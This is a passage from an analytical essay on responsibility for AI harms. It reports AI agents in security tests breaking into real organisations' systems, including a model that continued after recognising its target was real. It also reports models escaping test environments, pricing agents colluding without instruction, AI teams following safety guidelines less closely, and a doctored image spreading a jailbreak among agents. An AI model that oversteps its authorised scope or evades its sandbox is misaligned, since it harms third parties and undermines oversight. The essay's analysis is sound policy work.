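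Officials have more power. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate requests for information from senators of both parties. In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about the incidents, safeguards and some of the companies' marketing, and reportedly plans to question their top executives.

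The California lawsuit of 16 November covers the July attack and at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of NBC News' coverage in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, adds that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public. If that is true, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of them. No court has yet tested these claims. No payment to Hugging Face or its customers is publicly known, and civil penalties would not compensate them.

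The July attack is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap. Several organisations contributed to it, but one of them could have stopped the test, had received warnings, and now faces authorities that can impose consequences.

### One testing firm and four developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 past test runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. All three happened in tests involving Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several frontier developers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was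 in fact open, so Claude attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, the made-up company that Claude was meant to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published online ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

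Irregular then told other customers. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 29 July that its models had done something similar in a test with the same fault. The models had attacked a real website whose name again matched a fictional target's. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular said that it informed the relevant developers in late July and that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all part of one issue.

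| Developer | How it learned | When the public learned | Cause it gave | Known action by an authority since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search | 30 July; a fourth incident later | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which both could have caught | FTC subpoena |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | 4 August | A misconfigured testing environment | FTC subpoena |
| Meta | Apparently from Irregular | First week of August | A configuration error by Irregular | None |
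| Google | Apparently from Irregular | 18 September | Google confirmed the breaches; Irregular gave the cause | None |

Meta's case involved its model Muse Spark 1.1 and one outside company, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. Google's model Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it describes the Irregular incident as separate, although some coverage, including the eSecurity Planet article, grouped the two together. Irregular was also not involved in a third set of incidents, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to make an exercise realistic. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest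 another developer's models. AISI's monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and its staff contained it within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. It acknowledged that it had not explained to the agents what they could use the internet for.

### When each party could have prevented the harm

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing firm Irregular, traces the problem to one scenario. The firm's engineers had missed that the fictional name matched a real web address, and internet access was on when it should have been off. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced ones. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure and said the fix was straightforward, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

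Irregular argued that the disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Both ways of counting are useful. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know there was one fault to fix, but each organisation that an AI model broke into suffered its own harm and may have its own legal claim.

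Constantin thinks the shared cause makes this a story about how developers manage a supplier rather than how powerful the models are. That is mostly right, but it leaves out the models' training, which only the developers controlled. In all four runs of Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion in a different test. These cases are too few to amount to a controlled comparison, as Anthropic cautions, but they suggest that training can affect how much damage a badly configured test does.

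Anthropic says that either it or Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more carefully. It is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Either company here could probably have prevented the harm alone with a careful check, unlike the five companies with weakly guarded models. Either could therefore answer for the risk, and the remaining dispute is over how to divide the blame and the cost. A regulator can require both companies to check without settling that dispute.

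It makes sense to require both the developer and the tester to check, because each can catch faults the other misses. If each overlooks one faulty connection in ten and they check independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the developer stops checking because it pays the tester to check, one in ten gets through.

It is harder to establish what the two companies had agreed. Calling the fault a misunderstanding suggests that they never properly confirmed who would make sure the test was sealed off. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered that question or most of the others. A single member of Congress can't compel it to answer. He also pointed out that the April incident had gone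 undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. That should allow METR to look for earlier warning signs, which it could not do properly at OpenAI.

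The organisations whose systems the models entered are in a weaker position. An organisation that hasn't noticed a break-in can't sue over it, so it depends on the developer or the tester to disclose it. When The Record examined Irregular's post, neither the firm nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. No compensation is publicly known. The FTC reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies too, but no public action against Irregular has followed.

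The order of the disclosures also shows that developers were under little pressure to come forward. Irregular said it had timed its post to follow comments from "all relevant customers", but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had spoken publicly by then. Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's. Anthropic, which searched its own records and published first, received letters from Congress and a subpoena. Unless a law requires prompt reporting of such incidents, other developers may conclude that it is safer not to search their records.

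In all these tests, somebody in the chain could have prevented the harm, and investigators could work out who. In other cases, nobody in the chain has both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent it.

### Open-weight models that others have altered

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known work that used the research model and related models, and had locked away their weights. It could do this because, unlike a developer that has published a model's weights, it held all the copies.

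Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with break-ins. A stranger retrains it to stop refusing and posts the new version online. A hosting company offers it for download, and somebody uses it to break into a clinic. The developer knew that people might remove the safeguards, but no longer controlled the model. The person who retrained it controlled the change, but may be anonymous and have no money. The host could delete its copy, but others would remain. The attacker is the most to blame and may be the hardest to find. A licence might have forbidden all of this, but the developer could not have detected the breach or stopped it.

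A duty on the developer can do most good just before it publishes the weights, because that is the last time it has both knowledge and control. Legislators could require the developer to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The defence that somebody else changed the model is weak if the change was easy to foresee. The developer has a better defence if comparable open-weight models already exist, because publishing one more then adds little risk, and no single developer is responsible for all of it.

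### Abilities that appear after release

A developer can also release a model that passes every available safety test, and other people can then make it more dangerous without changing its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways they can do this.

One technique is to give the model more computing power while it works on an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, the generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). The technique can bring a freely available model closer to a guarded one, which makes the guards less useful. The user, and perhaps the cloud company, decides how much computing power to use.

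Builders can also surround a model with software that gives it tools, breaks a job into steps or makes several copies work together. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. Such systems cost far less than training a model, and anyone can copy a good design once somebody has worked it out.

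Finally, someone can combine a model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or research on dangerous pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. The developer can't test the combination because it can't get the data. The holder is often a government, which can run the test but may answer to no higher authority.

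These additions make it unreasonable to hold a developer to a promise that it has found everything its model could ever do. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more practical question: what could someone with given resources get the model to do in a given time? Based on the answer, a regulator could hold the developer responsible for what an ordinary customer or a moderately funded criminal could foreseeably achieve, and hold whoever built a more powerful system responsible for the rest.

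Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, and a developer benefits when attention moves from its models to other people's systems. But they do not propose to relieve developers of their present duties, and they want more monitoring after release. This demands a lot of a company that runs the model on its own servers, because it can see how customers use the model and cut them off. Even if it did not know about a dangerous combination at release, it can learn about it later and still act. The developer of an open-weight model may learn the same thing but be unable to do anything about it.

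### Agents whose operator nobody can identify

For five days in July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose it was. Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to work this out because both were investigating. OpenAI had found the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. An operator that wanted to hide would have shared nothing and might have left fewer traces.

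The traces can also point to the wrong company. In AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An investigator who looked only at the token might have blamed that developer for what OpenAI's model did. Reed and colleagues warn that agents can recruit other agents, including untrustworthy ones, so even a known operator may be several steps away from the agent that does the damage.

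When nobody knows who operates an agent, often the only thing missing is evidence. If the agent uses a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have records of the account and the conversation. A cloud company may know who rented the machine. A court can order both to hand over what they have, and once the operator is identified, it becomes the obvious party to pursue. If an agent has outlived its owner, however, even perfect records would lead to somebody who can no longer control it.

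Working out who is responsible becomes much harder when the agent runs an altered open-weight model on a private computer. The original developer has no record of the conversation, the person who removed the safeguards may never have dealt with the operator, and there may be no cloud company to ask. If the operator also added the tools that made the attack possible, nobody else knew this agent existed or had any way to switch it off.

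## Harms that no single system causes

Some harms have no single source, even when investigators have all the records, know every developer and deployer, and find that each system passed its safety tests. This can happen when systems respond to one another, when many of them make the same mistake, or when small changes add up over years. These cases differ from harm by an untraceable agent on a private computer, because somebody built that agent and set it running.

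Testing one system at a time is a poor way to find such harms. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by 44 contributors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will increasingly interact. Goemans and colleagues also accept that widespread use can have effects that nobody can predict by studying a model alone.

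### Prices that rise without an agreement

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by how people wanted the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may end up in conflict. Agents that are supposed to compete may instead cooperate in ways that harm the public. Researchers have studied this unwanted cooperation closely in markets, where they can measure it by its effect on prices.

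Automated pricing can go wrong even when each seller's rule looks sensible. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One program set its price just below its rival's, while the other set its price about 27% above its rival's, so each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter. Either program would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

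Drivers in Germany seem to have paid more for petrol after stations there began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), whose study Hammond and colleagues summarise, found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted an algorithm, but rose by 28% if both did. Testing one station's algorithm against a competitor without one would therefore have found nothing wrong. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted an algorithm.

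Agents built on large language models can keep prices high too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments by Fish and colleagues in which such agents set prices for competing firms. The agents charged more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes to their instructions made a large difference. They seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against a price cut. When the researchers added a concern about price wars to an agent's written reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, prices rose significantly.

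Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where high prices should be harder to sustain. Two firms sell identical goods, and the cheaper one gets all the customers, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up close to that price, though some needed millions of rounds.

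The results for language-model agents depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high when they played against each other. Agents that received a summary of past results and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost.

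A seller's technical choices can therefore affect whether customers overpay, and the model's developer may know nothing about those choices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than an agent's instructions and the underlying model. An auditor would also need to know what competing sellers use, since the same agent behaves differently against different rivals.

Other experiments suggest that high prices are easily disrupted. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that gave great weight to future profits priced 22% above the competitive level. Three agents priced 36% above it, but the figure fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Giving agents different information cut the excess from 22% to 7%. When a language-model agent faced a conventional learning algorithm, cooperation broke down because the algorithm could not interpret the agent's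 pricing signals.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) is less reassuring about larger markets. GPT-4 ran its simulated firms, choosing how much to produce rather than what to charge. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the level that theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate, and a version with six firms supported the finding. All these markets are much simpler than real ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what shoppers would pay. The more useful finding is that similar agents with similar information cooperate more easily, so a regulator could sensibly look first at markets where every seller buys the same tool.

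It is hard to hold any one company responsible when sellers' AI pricing agents collude. Each seller has bought a lawful tool and told it to make money, and no seller can keep the market price high unless its rivals' agents respond. Competition law generally punishes agreements, and here nobody has agreed to anything. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* offers a partial answer. Authorities already judge companies by what they do, because they can't read executives' minds, and they could judge pricing agents the same way.

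Responsibility is clearer when all the agents work for one company. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved better business results but followed the guidelines less closely, even though each agent had been trained to follow them. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) suggests one reason, which is that agents in a team tend to keep to their assigned task even when they notice harm they would have tried to stop if working alone.

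Keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also be dangerous. *Aligning AI Teams* proposes making agents aware of the whole team's safety goals and giving them the authority to act on those goals. The company that assembled the team can test it and make these changes, so that company is responsible for the risk even if no single agent is at fault. Hammond and colleagues add that people can misuse several models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

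### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems doing harm together predates today's AI. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of the debt crisis in Greece. The main indices were down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

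Mother Jones (2010) quotes the report's account of how the crash began. At 2.32 p.m., Waddell & Reed Financial, an investment company in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth more than $4 billion. These contracts track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

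This rule works well if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. But many of the day's traders were high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within moments and try not to hold much. They began passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

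This kind of trading adds volume without adding buyers who want to keep the contracts. If it raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would sell 4,500 a minute under the 9% rule instead of 900, even though hardly any new buyers wanted them. The fall in price then spread to ordinary shares because other traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the shares that the contracts track. A five-second pause on the futures exchange gave buyers time to return.

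*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, concluded that "there was no one culprit". *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the exchange's trading records, found that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and that they traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. Those three days amounted to a test of their programs in a live market, and no crash occurred. On 6 May the same programs were running in a market that had changed.

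Some of those involved were at fault. The seller could have set a price below which its program would stop. American authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for placing large orders that he did not intend to fill, and said that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty. The fall might have been smaller if either party had acted better, but neither controlled how thousands of other programs would respond.

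Chilton therefore wanted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A circuit breaker works no matter whose program started the fall, and an exchange can operate one without understanding any of the programs. Few other settings where AI agents interact have an operator that, like an exchange, can stop them all at once.

### When many systems make the same mistake

Systems can also do harm together without interacting. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so thousands of products may depend on a handful of them. A flaw in one model then appears in every product built on it. Deployers can choose models from different companies, but that helps less than one would expect.

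*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. The first dataset had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

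Models from the same company shared more of their errors, as expected. More surprisingly, more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both failed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions. Whatever the cause, models that share errors are less able to catch each other's mistakes.

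Developers often rely on one model to grade another's work. In the study, each grader scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A developer that checks its models mainly with its own other models may therefore miss the errors they share, and its test results will look better than they should.

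### Ten employers and one applicant

Shared mistakes matter even if no system becomes less accurate. Suppose ten employers receive applications from the same people, and each uses an AI system to choose the top quarter for interview. In the first column of the table, the ten systems decide independently, and in the second, all ten employers use the same system.

| | Ten independent systems | Ten copies of one system |
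|---|---|---|
| Average interviews per applicant | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Applicants with no interview | 5.6% | 75% |
| Applicants with ten interviews | about one in a million | 25% |

If ten employers use independent systems that each reject 75% of applicants, an applicant has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of being rejected by all ten. If they share one system, an applicant rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them, so the chance is 75%. Each employer interviews a quarter of its applicants either way, so an auditor who examined only one employer would see the same rejection rate. Detecting the difference requires following applicants across employers.

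Kim and colleagues tested how close real models come to either extreme. They asked 20 models, released by five companies up to 2024, to rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In simulations with 20 employers, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview. That is far more than the roughly 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if each employer independently rejected 75% of applicants, but far fewer than if every employer used the same model. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job and ought to have been rejected everywhere.

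Shared judgment also has advantages. When Kim and colleagues let each employer hire only one person, applicants with offers often had several to choose from and were more likely to get a job they preferred. Success also depended less on having time to apply widely. People who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one when all employers used one model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

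Employers did best when each used a recent model, because accuracy mattered more to them than variety. An employer therefore has a good reason to buy one of the best models available, even if its rivals' models make the same mistakes. Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on the errors that different companies' systems share.

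Similar systems are also vulnerable to the same attacks. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation with up to a million agents, in which one doctored image made an agent ignore its safeguards and pass the image on. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If affected agents doubled in number at each step, 20 steps would reach a million. Variety among agents would slow such an attack, just as it made pricing agents worse at cooperating.

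### Harm that builds up

Some harms build up so gradually that no single event marks them. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor who checked just one rewrite might have found acceptable. Newer models would probably lose less at each step, but many small losses could still add up.

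The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this idea to whole societies in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk, in her terms, is a sudden and overwhelming event, such as an AI system escaping control and seizing power. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. A later inquiry might blame the final shock, although the earlier damage had made it fatal.

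*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose control of their societies even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI supplied most of the work and the revenue, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that depend on oil.

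Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in jobs AI could do faster and more cheaply will lose business to one that doesn't. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another, because people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity could eventually be unable to reverse the process.

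There are good objections to this argument. People might keep control through ownership and votes, much as shareholders control companies they don't work for. Supporters of Kulveit's argument can reply that property and votes protect people only as far as the state respects them, and it might stop doing so. Well-designed AI might also help people notice what is happening and organise against it. Earlier waves of automation mostly coincided with higher wages and wider voting rights, although those machines still needed many workers to run them.

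A more practical objection is that almost any social problem can be made to fit the theory of gradual disempowerment. If falling trust, rising inequality and weak parliaments all count as signs of it, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it. Legislators can't act on the theory until someone identifies a trend to measure and separates the effect of AI from other causes. Economists have tried to do this for young workers' jobs.

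### Young workers as a test case

In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published an analysis of American payroll records. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups and does not mean that AI has put 19% of young people out of work.

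Other researchers doubt that AI caused the gap. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Recent graduates had also started entering these jobs less often. Rising interest rates and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom are plausible causes, since both hit many of the same occupations.

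Some studies find that AI has had hardly any effect on jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average changes. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, the Budget Lab at Yale, working with the Brookings Institution, found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations in the United States.

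These results conflict less than they seem to. An average for all workers can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners, and studies that end in 2024 or 2025 provide little evidence about the much stronger systems that followed. The decline started too early for AI to be the only cause, but that doesn't explain why the gap was larger in 2026 than a year earlier, if the two Stanford figures are comparable. Most likely, young people in exposed jobs have fallen behind and AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody yet knows how much.

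Even if AI explained the whole gap, it would be hard to say who should answer for it. A developer can test whether a model writes good code, but those tests cannot show how many junior programmers its customers will decide not to hire. Each employer may reasonably save the cost of training beginners and plan to recruit experienced staff from elsewhere. If most employers do this, fewer experienced people will be available in ten years. A single employer could not prevent the shortage by training more beginners, and might lose the people it trained to its rivals.

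### What a developer could take on

A developer could come closest to owning the mistakes that its own customers share. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may be able to see the same error at a hundred companies, each of which would notice only its own case. It could warn them all, correct the model, and release updates in stages so that a faulty one doesn't reach every customer at once. The developer could therefore trace and reduce the harm, and under the ownership test the main thing missing would be a legal duty to do so. It would still miss errors that its model shares with rivals' models. Kim and colleagues think the organisations that rank models should track these errors, since they already have every model's answers to the same questions.

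A developer will find it harder to take responsibility for how agents interact. It can test copies of its model against one another and against rivals' models, and recommend settings that keep prices competitive. It might notice that several sellers in one market use its model to set their prices. But those sellers have good reason to keep their pricing data from a company that also serves their competitors, and the developer can't see agents that run elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help rival developers test their agents together, because commercial secrecy may prevent them from arranging it themselves.

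When changes build up across a society, a developer can mainly supply information. Anthropic, for example, publishes figures in its Economic Index on the kinds of work people give its models. If every large developer published comparable figures, economists could more easily separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. A developer could fairly have a duty to report what it sees, but it can't decide how many graduates a bank hires.

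## What competition between companies and between states leaves unowned

Each developer decides how quickly to build its own next model, but perhaps no one is responsible for the speed of AI development as a whole. Competitors may overtake a company that slows down, and Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it dropped its pause pledge. Governments face a similar problem, and fewer courts and inspectors can restrain them.

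### Why each company goes fast

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose between going slow, which leaves time for safety work, and going fast. The invented numbers below stand for everything a firm cares about, including its profits and its own chance of avoiding a disaster.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

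If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and 1 by going fast. Going fast is better for A by one point either way, and B faces the same choice. So both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had gone slow.

More trust between A and B would not help, because A gains a point by breaking its promise even if it is certain that B will go slow. A penalty for going fast helps if it outweighs that point. With a fine of 2, A does better by going slow whatever B does. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be more than 2, because a firm expects to pay it only half the time.

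Verification can work without a fine if the firms face the same choice repeatedly. Two firms that stay slow for ten rounds earn 30 points each. If A goes fast in the first round, and B notices and goes fast from then on, A gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. If B needs seven rounds to notice, A gets 31, which is more than it would earn by staying slow. The arrangement is also fragile near the end, because a firm that expects no further rounds loses nothing by cheating. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead may believe it is in that position.

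*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, looks for ways out of this situation. In terms of the table, cooperation becomes more likely if firms gain more by going slow together (a higher 3), gain less by cheating (a lower 4), lose less when a rival cheats (a higher 0) or suffer more when everybody races (a lower 1). The paper also lists trust, which starts to matter once the payoffs have changed. Suppose customers avoid careless developers, so that going fast against a slow rival brings 2 points instead of 4. A then does better by going slow whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. The paper recommends correcting false beliefs about a race, doing joint research, opening development to oversight and rewarding high standards.

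The two firms in the table are equals. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which some teams are ahead. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first very powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that everyone escapes disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

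Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore overtakes whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e* (or 1, if that is lower). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead doubles, the chance falls to 20%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, the chance is 80%.

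A large lead therefore makes this race safer, which gives some support to Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay in front. If this holds in practice, inspectors should be more willing to tell competitors about a company's safeguards than about how powerful its next system is. But the model has no regulator and no binding agreements. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in 2026 systems from several companies did damage while the race was still going on.

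### What happened when companies slowed down

People in the industry often say that no company can slow down alone. In 2026 two of the leading developers tried it.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI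 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the delay did not follow an incident.

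| Company | What it held back | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier training, August | Weeks | Over |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months until a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Continuing, and may be extended |
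| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Continuing |

Their rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, a site that mostly republishes other people's work, reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

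Both companies say that slowing down set them back against competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes a real competitive disadvantage from its September pause, which the company began without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, though. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and other news in the same essay may have pleased investors.

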